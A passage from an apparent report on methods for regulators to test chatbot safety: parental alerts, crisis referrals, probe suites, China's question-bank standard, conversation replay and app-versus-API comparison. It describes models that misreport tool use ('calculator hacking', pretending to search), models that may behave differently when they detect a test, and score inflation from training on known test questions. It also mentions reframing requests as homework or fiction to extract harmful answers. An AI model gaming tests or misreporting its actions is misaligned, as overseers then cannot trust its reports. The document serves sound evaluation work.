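A convincing test of crisis safeguards may lead someone to respond as if the crisis were real. Brinsa (2026), in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, reports that a small team of trained reviewers at OpenAI decides whether to warn a parent. OpenAI also notifies linked parents when a teenager has broken its rules on violence, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. A company that believes a life is in danger may call the police.

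The team therefore needs a plan before the first message:

1. Use parent accounts, phone numbers and email addresses that the team controls, and have somebody watch them during the test and for several days afterwards.
2. Save any alert with the time it arrived, and record it as a result.
3. If the police or an ambulance service makes contact, tell them immediately that nobody is in danger, and give them an official who can confirm it.
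4. If a company employee asks whether the user is safe, end the test and explain. Keep other test accounts on separate devices and connections so that the company can't easily identify them too.

Large tests can also burden the people who review real crises, which sample-size formulas don't account for. For example, 299 simulated suicidal crises could send these reviewers 299 false cases. A regulator that needs that many tests might run most of them on a copy of the service with human review switched off, and use the live service only for a small test of the alerts themselves.

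### Why most test parents got no alert

ChatGPT for Teens can alert a parent by email, text message or push notification when a conversation suggests a serious risk. To find out what triggers an alert, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent account. They had the four personas disclose suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

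The testers did get four alerts on two other accounts, which they used for weeks of crisis prompts. Before the launch, an account registered to a 13-year-old produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, the other account produced two, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history, not on how serious a message is.

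OpenAI disagreed, saying in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". The company had told the institute, which shared a draft before publication, that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. OpenAI later added this to a help page. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. They stood by their interpretation but did not say how many accounts were in each group.

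That number matters because the experiment is small. Take 12 accounts as a round figure. If the chance of an alert were 22 per cent on each, and the accounts were independent, all 12 would stay silent 5 per cent of the time. The upper bound on the chance of an alert is therefore about 22 per cent, and it rises quickly if fewer accounts count:

| Silent accounts that count as independent tests | Upper bound on the chance of an alert |
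|---|---|
| All 12 | 22% |
| 6, if half were linked for too short a time | 39% |
| 4, if accounts with the same persona always get the same result | 53% |

Even so, the test is strong evidence that the alert system doesn't usually work. If each account had a 90 per cent chance of producing an alert, the chance of getting none from just four independent accounts would be 1 in 10,000. OpenAI's objection is serious for the accounts linked for less than three hours, but it doesn't explain why the others produced no alerts. The objection also reveals a gap in protection, since a parent who links an account during a crisis would presumably want alerts to work that evening.

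The cause is harder to establish because the accounts that produced alerts differed from those that didn't in several ways. They were paid accounts, had more history and had probably been linked for longer. The type of crisis also matters. OpenAI did not switch on alerts for eating disorders until 10 September, so tests of them before that date could not have produced any.

A few weeks later, CCDH ran a test that helps separate these explanations. From 13 to 16 October, its researchers used four free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one each for the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. They linked each to a parent account at least a day before testing. Brinsa reports that the British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian ones received nothing in at least five days of checking.

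| | Institute, silent accounts | Institute, accounts with alerts | CCDH, UK and Ireland | CCDH, US and Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or paid | Free | Paid | Free | Free |
| Sensitive history | None | Up to several weeks | A few days at most | A few days at most |
| Time linked before testing | Under three hours for some, longer for others | Not comparable, as testing lasted weeks | At least a day | At least a day |
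| Alerts | None | Four | Three | None |

The British and Irish results show that an alert does not always require a paid account or weeks of sensitive history. The American and Canadian results show that linking accounts for a day is not always enough to produce one. Location may play a part, since the institute's accounts that got no alerts were also in the US, but its four alerts came from there too. Chance could also explain the pattern, because there were only four CCDH accounts. If two of the four got alerts at random, they would be the British and Irish ones one time in six.

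A better experiment would vary one feature at a time, for example by linking half of a set of identical new accounts one hour before the test and the other half one day before. It needn't be large if the alerts work well. If 14 independent accounts all produced an alert, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that such conversations trigger an alert at least 80 per cent of the time.

The regulator should also set a deadline for alerts. OpenAI's target is an hour, but Common Sense Media found in an earlier assessment that alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late. Under a one-hour rule, an alert that comes the next day should count as a failure, even though the system eventually detected the problem.

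### Did ChatGPT for Teens refer more users to help?

The institute's main test was much larger. It covered more than 4,000 prompts in two periods, from 13 July to 17 August and from 25 August to 28 September, with roughly half before the launch and half after. This let the testers put the same mental-health prompts to accounts registered to 13-year-olds both times. The results for the 201 that warranted a crisis resource were:

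| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute requires a chatbot to detect at least 95 per cent of clear crisis disclosures in its most serious categories. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave some resource in 88 per cent of cases in both periods. Over all 201 prompts, the figure after launch was 74 per cent. If the prompts are independent, the margin of error is about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 74 and 95 per cent.

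The changes between the periods are less certain. On the same assumption, the fall from 77 to 74 per cent is well within the margin of error of about 8 points, while the ten-point fall in hotline referrals is just outside its margin. Most of the fall in referrals came from a few topics. The share of replies to depression prompts that named a hotline dropped from 63 to 3 per cent, which looks like a real change in behaviour.

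The new teen settings may not have caused the difference between the two periods, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model in that time, as the institute acknowledges. OpenAI switched on the settings gradually, so testers could have compared accounts with and without them on the same days, when a change in the model was more likely to affect both groups. The institute also did not measure how often its reviewers agreed with each other.

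Common Sense Media also has a possible conflict of interest, because it receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests. In this case it gave OpenAI the worst possible rating, so any bias in the company's favour can't have decided the result.

### How often ChatGPT gave harmful answers to CCDH

CCDH tested how often ChatGPT would give dangerous information to a child. Its researchers asked it 30 questions from each of the four accounts, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm, and opened a new conversation for each question. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41 per cent) harmful. Some of those answers included crisis resources alongside the dangerous information, so they would have passed a test that checked only for a helpline number.

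The researchers then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the 71 safe answers trying to get a harmful one instead, often by describing the question as homework, research or fiction. Brinsa puts the final count at 98 harmful results out of 120, or 82 per cent.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes this as a doubling of the share of harmful responses "with simple bypass techniques". But the 82 per cent is a running total that includes the 49 answers that needed no persistence. Of the 71 conversations in which researchers persisted, another 49 turned harmful, or 69 per cent. OpenAI paused the Irish account partway through this stage, and the researchers counted the unfinished attempts there as safe. That choice favours the company, but it was fair because pausing the account is itself a safeguard.

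The Wilson interval for 49 in 120 runs from 32 to 50 per cent if the answers are independent. They probably aren't, because each question appears four times. If ChatGPT gives dangerous dieting advice to an American account, it is likely to give similar advice to a Canadian one. The design effect widens the interval:

| Assumption about the four answers to a question | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
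|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 120 | 32–50% |
| Fairly alike (ρ = 0.5) | 48 | 28–55% |
| Always the same result (ρ = 1) | 30 | 25–58% |

Even these intervals assume that the 30 questions were drawn at random from a larger set, but the researchers chose them. The intervals are best read as a rough guide to what another 30 questions of the same kind might produce. If the group asked the same 30 again, the result would probably change less.

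Every question in the test concerned a dangerous subject, while most of teenagers' chats do not. Neither 41 nor 82 per cent is therefore the rate at which ordinary teenagers get harmful answers, as Brinsa also points out. If one conversation in 500 raised such a question and 41 per cent of those produced a harmful answer, the violation rate among all conversations would be about 0.08 per cent. On a service where teenagers hold ten million conversations a month, that would still be about 8,200 harmful answers.

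The 41 per cent figure may not be accurate even for conversations about dangerous subjects. Real teenagers may ask vaguer questions, which could make the answers safer, or hint at a crisis in slang that the safeguards miss. The 82 per cent figure also depends on how long the researchers persisted, and would probably have been lower with a limit of five minutes instead of 20.

These limits matter less if the rule allows no failures. Newsroom America quotes the group as saying, "The stakes are too high for safeguards to fail even once." By that standard, one harmful answer shows a failure, and the percentage only indicates how easily a tester can find another.

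OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that CCDH does not apply its method consistently across AI products. The objection would be valid if the figures were used to rank chatbots, but it has little bearing on whether ChatGPT's answers were harmful. CCDH has also tested other products, and in its March investigation with CNN, eight of ten chatbots helped testers posing as teenagers to plan violent attacks.

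### Testing procedures as well as answers

A mystery shopper can also check duties that concern what the company does around the conversation. Fixed features often need very few tests. For example, parents can set "Quiet Hours", when ChatGPT is supposed to be unavailable to their child. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teenager could get around this by changing the time zone on the device. One demonstration is enough to prove the flaw, and OpenAI can repeat the steps to confirm it.

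Testing break reminders takes a little more planning. In nearly 2,000 prompts on ChatGPT for Teens, the institute's testers saw only two reminders, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of nearly 400 prompts spread over several chats, which suggests that the software tracks the length of each chat rather than the time spent in the app.

The accounts were in California, where SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to show known minors a reminder at least every three hours. Even if the law covers ChatGPT, this result doesn't prove a breach, because a session that stops at three hours may end just before the reminder. A regulator could run two sessions of three and a half hours, one in a single chat and one spread across many chats. If a reminder appeared only in the single-chat session, the regulator would have to decide whether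 opening a new chat restarts the three-hour period.

CCDH has also tested whether OpenAI answers complaints. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test using an account for "Mimi", an invented 13-year-old in Dublin. On 16 September 2025, researchers used the account for two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful responses separately through OpenAI's form for EU users. They watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks. OpenAI replied once, after seven days, and did not identify which report it was answering.

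The count of 19 unanswered reports in that time needs no confidence interval, but it is hard to generalise to other users because the 20 reports are closer to one test than to 20 independent ones. They all came from one account on one day, so OpenAI may have treated them as a single complaint or as spam, and one reply could have covered several.

The test also doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to acknowledge notices of illegal content and tell the sender what they decided. Lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot's own replies count as hosted content, and harmful advice is not always illegal. For a stronger test, a regulator could send one report from each of 20 unconnected accounts over a couple of months, check the spam folders, and record separately whether OpenAI acknowledged each report, gave a decision and explained it.

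## Running prepared prompts and replayed conversations

Mystery shoppers can hold perhaps a few hundred careful conversations, while software can put thousands of prepared prompts to a chatbot in an afternoon. A set of these prompts, called a probe suite, is therefore the cheapest way to get many results, and a regulator can give the same prompts to every service and every new version. The results are hard to relate to real use because the tester chose the prompts. Replay helps by using the openings of real conversations instead.

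### Building a probe suite

Testers can find a failure only if a prompt gives the chatbot a chance to fail, so they start by listing the situations in which a service might break the rule. For crisis referrals, these might include plain statements of intent, hints, slang, questions about methods and worries about a friend. Testers then vary the wording, the language and the length of the conversation before the disclosure. Five situations, five wordings, four languages and three lengths make 300 tests, but these tests are not independent of one another. Native speakers should write the prompts in each language, because a literal translation of English slang may not be an expression people use.

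A good test suite checks both sides of a rule's boundary. Lin and colleagues give the example of a bank's chatbot that may raise a customer's cash limit only after the customer correctly gives two of four personal details. The chatbot should raise the limit in a test that supplies two correct details, and ask for another detail in a test that supplies only one. A suite for crisis referrals could pair a message from a user who is thinking about suicide with one from a pupil writing an essay about *Romeo and Juliet*.

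The harmless half of each pair catches over-refusal, which a suite of only dangerous requests would miss. Testers should report the two failure rates separately so that a company can't offset dangerous answers with helpful ones.

Multi-turn tests need a script. Each test in Lin and colleagues' suites contains the user's messages in order, descriptions of correct and incorrect behaviour, and a limit on the number of turns. Every test starts in a fresh session, so one conversation can't affect the next.

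There are usually too many possible tests to run them all. In one experiment, Lin and colleagues had 126 statements of what a chatbot should do and 91 ways of changing a test, such as leaving out a required detail. That makes 11,466 pairs, of which a run could try only 400. Their software used earlier results to choose which changes to try next. To test the finished suites, the team planted eight faults in an airline's chatbot and eight in a shop's. The suites detected all eight faults in the airline's chatbot but only four in the shop's, so a faulty chatbot can pass even a carefully built suite.

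A suite also loses value once the company knows what is in it. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 per cent of new questions acceptably, and the company has seen 60 per cent of the test questions and corrected the chatbot's answers to them. The chatbot will then score 92 per cent. Keeping the questions secret is difficult because every test sends them to the company's own servers, so the regulator has to keep writing new ones. If it also reuses some old questions, it can compare the pass rates. A chatbot that passes 98 per cent of 500 old questions and 85 per cent of 500 equally difficult new ones has probably been trained on the old ones.

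### What a clean run covers

The upper bound from a probe suite applies only to the population the prompts came from. Suppose testers generate 10,000 messages about suicide in standard English, and the chatbot handles all of them correctly. The upper bound is 0.03 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of real users in crisis write in slang, and the chatbot fails half of them. The violation rate among real crisis conversations is then at least 2.5 per cent, over 80 times the bound. If the chatbot correctly handled 100,000 messages from the same generator, the bound would fall to 0.003 per cent, but the real rate would not change.

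Some test suites aren't samples from a wider population. If experts write 500 prompts and the tester runs all 500, the result describes how the chatbot handled those prompts. It can't show how the chatbot would handle a prompt the experts didn't think of.

### China's 90 per cent rule

China has built a legal regime on prepared questions. Generative AI services that could influence or mobilise the public must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supports that process and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has published an English translation as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions explains that the "T" marks a recommended standard, which becomes mandatory in practice when the regulator relies on it.

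The standard requires at least 90 per cent of sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. Its Appendix B describes three banks of questions:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum drawn at random | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of every risk |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
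| Questions the chatbot should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The banks must cover every language and type of content the service offers and be updated at least once a month. The third bank checks for over-refusal with questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, customs and ethnic groups. The requirements for the banks don't mention multi-turn conversations, so a company could comply using only single questions.

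The 90 per cent pass mark applies to questions meant to provoke bad answers, so it doesn't mean that a tenth of the replies users receive may break the rules. The standard also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter may stop some of the failures from reaching users.

The standard applies the pass mark directly to the sample, with no allowance for chance. If a service's true pass rate is exactly 90 per cent, it will fail a test of 1,000 questions about half the time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true pass rate is at least 90 per cent, 916 of the 1,000 answers (91.6 per cent) must pass.

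| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing with a mark of 900 | Chance of passing with a mark of 916 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |
| 94% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The lower mark is about equally fair to the company and the public, while the higher one puts the burden of proof on the company. For questions the chatbot should refuse, the standard's mark is 285 refusals out of 300, and putting the burden on the company would raise it to 292. All these figures are based on the assumption that the question bank is very large. If the bank holds 2,000 questions and the chatbot always answers a given question the same way, 912 passes out of 1,000 are enough, but the result covers only those 2,000 questions.

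Whoever builds the bank can also influence the score by choosing how many questions to give each risk. The standard requires at least 50 questions for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14, a total of 1,130. The remaining 870 can be assigned to any of the risks. Suppose a chatbot fails 20 per cent of questions on the eight risks in the standard's first group, and 2 per cent of the rest. If all 870 go to the other groups, it scores 94.4 per cent and passes. If they all go to the first group, it scores 86.6 per cent and fails.

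### What the 31 risks include

The list covers much more than most other countries would define as safety. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The second covers discrimination. The others include commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, violations of individual rights such as defamation, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services.

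An answer fails if it contains any one of these risks, and each failure counts the same. Endangering someone's physical or mental health is one of 14 risks that each need only 20 questions, or 1 per cent of the smallest permitted bank. A chatbot could fail all 20 and still score 99 per cent. If it passed all 20 and the questions were independent, the upper bound on its failure rate for that risk would still be 14 per cent. A regulator that cares about a particular harm therefore needs a separate sample and pass mark for it.

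A low refusal rate doesn't show that the answers are accurate. Euronews (2026) describes a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in which researchers asked chatbots from China and elsewhere more than 100 questions about state politics. The Chinese chatbots were more likely to refuse or answer inaccurately. The standard's third test counts an inaccurate answer as a reply, so a chatbot could pass that test by repeating the official line.

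### How China enforces the standard

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing process, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use a model already on file had completed a simpler registration with local offices. The announcement doesn't include test scores or the number of rejections, so outsiders can't tell how many services fail or how narrowly the others pass.

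Known penalties have gone to companies that skipped the safety assessment. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) lists ten recent cases, two of which involve AI chat services, and mentions no failed score in either. The regulator took down a mini-program that had neither labelled its AI-generated content nor carried out the required assessment. It also warned a company whose two websites passed users' questions to several AI models without an assessment.

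The regulator also acts after services launch, which suggests that it doesn't fully trust the filing tests. Economic Daily's *清理违法违规信息600余万条 中央网信办出手整治AI应用乱象* (2026) reports that a campaign begun in April 2026 targets companies that haven't filed and those with weak content filters. In September, the regulator told the companies behind Doubao, Qwen and other leading chatbots to check their own services and get better at blocking content harmful to minors, according to Yangcheng Pai's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026).

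Stu Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that specialised agencies help companies pass the test. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then retesting, but it doesn't require the final test to use different questions. A high score may therefore partly reflect practice on the same bank. Officials may also ask for more questions than the published minimums. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cited reports that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions.

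CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

### Why a search for failures gives no rate

Many test suites, including China's, use questions chosen because they are likely to produce bad answers. Bad answers prove that the chatbot can fail, but their share depends on how hard the tester looked for such questions, as in CCDH's test.

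OpenAI has data that show how far such scores can depart from live failure rates. The company keeps a set of "challenging prompts", taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the results with failures in live ChatGPT traffic for four older models. The table shows some of the changes from one model to the next:

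| Type of content | Models compared | Failures on challenging prompts | Live failures per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% to 0% | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Hate | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 5.7% | 17.8 to 39.0 |
| Self-harm | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4.7% to 1.3% | 5.0 to 3.7 |

The test correctly predicted the direction of change for hate and self-harm. For violent wrongdoing, it suggested that the new model was more than twice as bad, but the live rate nearly halved. It found no extremism in any of the four models, although the live rate ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000.

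Difficult prompts are still worth running. Testers would need about 300,000 ordinary prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 replies. A good search for difficult prompts might find it in an hour, and the company could then fix it. Testers can also use the search results to choose which situations to add to their suite, provided they draw new prompts before estimating a rate.

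### Replaying real conversations

Replay replaces the tester's prompts with real ones. OpenAI calls its version "deployment simulation", and uses it to predict how often a new model will misbehave before releasing it. Williams and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, after removing identifying details.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
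3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have a judge label the replies, and use the share of violations as the prediction.
5. After release, have the same judge label live replies, and compare the two rates.

Prompts taken from the openings of real conversations include greetings, homework and recipes as well as dangerous requests, in roughly the proportions users send them. Testers don't have to guess how, for example, a frightened teenager would write. Real openings also look less like a test, which matters if a chatbot behaves differently when it detects one.

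The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, covering August 2025 to March 2026. Across all categories, many live rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay predicted the direction of 84 per cent of those changes. For the 13 changes where the two methods could be compared, replay predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts did so seven times.

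For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that replay scored no better on average than a much simpler method, which was to assume that every violation rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Its advantage appeared where behaviour had changed, and it was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5. A regulator would probably gain most from replay after a major update, when earlier rates are a poor guide.

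Individual predictions can be badly wrong. Replay predicted that 10.6 replies per 100,000 would encourage emotional reliance, but the live rate was 32.1. For self-harm content, the prediction was 5.5 and the live rate was 3.7. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The live rate was 21 times the prediction.

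To find the cause of such errors, the team gave GPT-5.4 openings from its own live conversations. Most of the large errors remained even with these real user messages, so the cause was probably a difference between the test setup and the real service. Without that difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Companies can fix their test setup, but an outside tester may not know how the real service is set up.

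The same judge labelled the replayed and the live replies, so good predictions don't prove that the labels are right. If the judge missed veiled encouragement of self-harm in both, the two rates would match and both would be too low.

Replay also misses some conversations and user reactions. The team left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. If people choose Temporary Chat for their most sensitive problems, the sample would underrepresent those problems. The new model also writes only one reply, and the user never reacts to it. Testing a rule about repeating a referral after the user declines help would therefore require openings in which the user has already declined, and the old model's replies would still have shaped those openings.

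Very rare failures are hard to find by replaying conversations. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky openings more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as an auditor can do with live conversations.

### Replay with public conversations

Regulators and researchers without access to a company's private conversations can replay public ones. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to the release of their de-identified chats. Sheahan and Carroll took the old conversations for their study from WildChat and replayed roughly 100,000 of them with each of the five OpenAI models.

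For the three most recent of those models, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of about 11. That is surprisingly good for predictions based on conversations two or three years old, given that the most common failures were thousands of times as frequent as the rarest. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations and 2.44 with WildChat.

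An error of this size matters less for a service far below the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 per cent and replay predicts 0.01 per cent, even an 11-fold error would leave the service compliant. A prediction of 0.5 per cent would not establish whether the service complies, because a twofold error would reach the limit. Running more WildChat conversations would not help, since most of the error comes from differences between WildChat and current use.

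The predictions were much worse for agentic behaviour, in which the model uses tools or carries out tasks over many steps. Sheahan and Carroll classed six of their 19 categories as most relevant to such behaviour, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Errors in those six categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat contains few agentic conversations. About two-thirds of the conversations in the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent contained only a greeting.

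Companion chatbots raise a similar problem. The people in WildChat, who talked to a free research chatbot in 2023, probably behaved differently from teenagers who talk to the same invented character every night. OpenAI's validation provides little evidence about companion services, so a regulator would want a new comparison with live data from them before relying on WildChat.

Public conversations may be more useful for comparing companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models with invented conversations, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. Switching to another OpenAI judge barely changed the order, but that doesn't rule out this bias. A ranking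 also doesn't show whether any of the models meets a tolerance.

### Weighting the results to match real use

If the mix of prompts in a test differs from real use, the tester can correct for the mix. The calculation divides conversations into groups and weights each group's failure rate by its share of live traffic:

estimated live violation rate = Σ w_g × r_g

Here w_g is the share of live conversations in group g, and r_g is the failure rate of the test prompts in that group. Suppose a regulator tests a rule against encouraging self-harm with 1,000 prompts from each of three groups:

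| Group | Failures in 1,000 prompts | Share of live conversations | Contribution to live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday subjects | 0 | 98.9% | 0% |
| Low mood | 10 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 80 | 0.1% | 0.008% |

The raw failure rate is 90 in 3,000, or 3 per cent, while the weighted estimate is 0.018 per cent. Quoting the raw rate as the live rate would overstate live failures by a factor of more than 160. But the relevant figure for users in crisis is still the 8 per cent.

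Most of the uncertainty comes from the group with no failures. After 1,000 prompts on everyday subjects without a failure, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is 0.3 per cent. Because the group makes up nearly all live traffic, it could add about 0.3 percentage points to the total, which is 16 times the whole estimate. To show that the live rate is low, the regulator would need to run many more everyday prompts, even though they seem the least interesting to test.

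For this calculation, the regulator needs each group's share of live conversations, for the same service and period as the claim. Usually only the company has this information. It can count the conversations in each group with a classifier and report only the totals, so officials needn't read the conversations. Someone has to check a random sample of the classifier's labels, because rare groups are easy to miscount. If suicidal thoughts appear in 0.2 per cent of conversations instead of 0.1, that group's contribution to the result doubles.

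Separate totals may not show how often two conditions occur together. Suppose a chatbot fails mainly in long conversations with teenagers. If teenagers hold 10 per cent of conversations and 10 per cent of conversations are long, then long conversations with teenagers could make up anything from zero to 10 per cent of the total. To find out, the regulator has to know beforehand that this combination matters and ask for it specifically.

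Weighting corrects only the mix of groups. It doesn't help if the test prompts within a group differ from what real users write, for example because experts wrote clear statements of suicidal intent and real users mostly hint at it. It also can't make up for a group that is missing from the suite. If the suite has no voice conversations and they make up 15 per cent of traffic, the failure rate for that 15 per cent is unknown. A cautious regulator could report a range for the overall failure rate, counting all the voice conversations as clean for the lower limit and as violations for the upper.

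Another approach uses past results to convert test scores into live rates. Williams and colleagues did this for the challenging prompts, using the scores and live rates of three earlier models to fit a separate line for each category. Replay gave a closer estimate than this method for six of the nine categories. Three models are very few for fitting a line, and for extremism all three had scored zero, so there was no pattern to learn from.

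Testers can use a small sample of live conversations to check whether the weighting worked. If the weighted estimate of 0.018 per cent were right, a random sample of 3,000 live conversations would contain three or more violations less than 2 per cent of the time. Finding that many would be a good reason to suspect a problem with the weights or the prompts.

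## Checking that the tested system is the one people use

Even well-chosen prompts tell a regulator little if they go to the wrong system. A chatbot app is a language model surrounded by other software, such as hidden instructions (the system prompt), content filters, memory and a router that may send different messages to different models. The company can change any of these without changing the name on the screen. A test may therefore describe a system that few users have:

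| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Access point | The tester uses the API, while the public uses the app |
| Version | The app runs a newer model or a different system prompt |
| Region or age settings | The tester's account belongs to an adult in another country |
| Experiments | The company is trying a new version on some users, but not on the tester |
| Timing | The company updates the model a week after the test and doesn't announce it |
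| Treatment of testers | The company or its software handles known test accounts differently |

Testers can easily miss experiments. If a trial version reaches 10 per cent of accounts, a tester with one account has a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it, however many conversations they run. If the trial version breaks a rule in 20 per cent of conversations and the ordinary version in 1 per cent, the true violation rate is 2.9 per cent, but the tester will probably find about 1 per cent. A tester needs 29 separate accounts for a 95 per cent chance that at least one is in the trial.

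### How far apps and APIs differ

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the API and the chat website for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent each question to both within seconds, from the same network, and repeated it five times. Across nine sets of questions, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but some gaps were much larger. On a test of whether a chatbot sides with users whichever version of a dispute they describe, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the API.

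The team then tried to make the API behave like the website by adding publicly circulating copies of the system prompts. The average gap, regardless of direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and reasoning settings didn't reliably close it either. Companies generally don't reveal which exact version wrote a reply, so some of the gap may come from different models running under the same name.

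Most of those questions tested knowledge and reasoning. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour closer to a crisis-referral rule, using 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who showed signs of delusion or believed in conspiracies. ChatGPT-4o, an old model, referred the user to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API, though this figure is rough because there were only 14 conversations per access point. ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller overall gap in the opposite direction, behaving worse in the app than through the API. A regulator therefore can't correct API results with a standard adjustment.

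The API and web versions of a chatbot can also diverge after a tester has found them similar. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, one version of Grok scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still 75, but the web average was 5.5, although the model name was the same.

These differences also limit what outsiders can learn from replay. When Sheahan and Carroll predicted live failure rates from public conversations, they generated the replies with the same safety software that ChatGPT uses. An outsider who replays the conversations through an ordinary API may get worse predictions.

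### Comparing replies from two access points

To check whether two access points differ, a tester can collect many replies to the same prompts from each. The tester then assesses whether both sets could come from one distribution, meaning that each possible reply has the same probability at both access points. Comparing single replies doesn't work, because one model will often answer the same prompt in different words.

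Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, published a method that needs only the text of the replies:

1. Send 25 prompts to each access point, about ten times each, to get 250 replies from each.
2. Compare replies to the same prompt in pairs, and measure the share of positions at which both have the same character or word fragment.
3. Average this similarity within each set of replies and between the two sets.
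4. Calculate the distance between the sets.

With A and B for the two access points and S for average similarity, the distance is:

distance = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

Suppose replies from the app match each other at 30 per cent of positions, replies from the API match each other at 34 per cent, and app replies match API replies at 25 per cent. The distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − (2 × 0.25), or 0.14. If both sets came from the same system, all three percentages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

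To see whether a distance of 0.14 could be due to chance, software shuffles the replies between the two sets, say 1,000 times, and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 50 shuffles give a distance of 0.14 or more, the difference is significant at the 5 per cent level.

In simulations with short replies, Gao and colleagues' method had a median power (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4 per cent against changes such as compressing the model to save money or adding a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024, they checked 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models. The method flagged 11 as different from the models Meta had published, and each audit cost less than $1. A regulator could use the same method to compare the replies British and American accounts receive, or this month's replies with last month's.

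### What the comparison misses

The method was poor at detecting small changes in numerical precision and less reliable at telling apart models from the same family. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also found that its power fell to about 5 per cent, no better than chance, when a fifth of the replies came from an altered model. A tester who pools replies from many accounts could therefore miss an experiment on a fifth of users.

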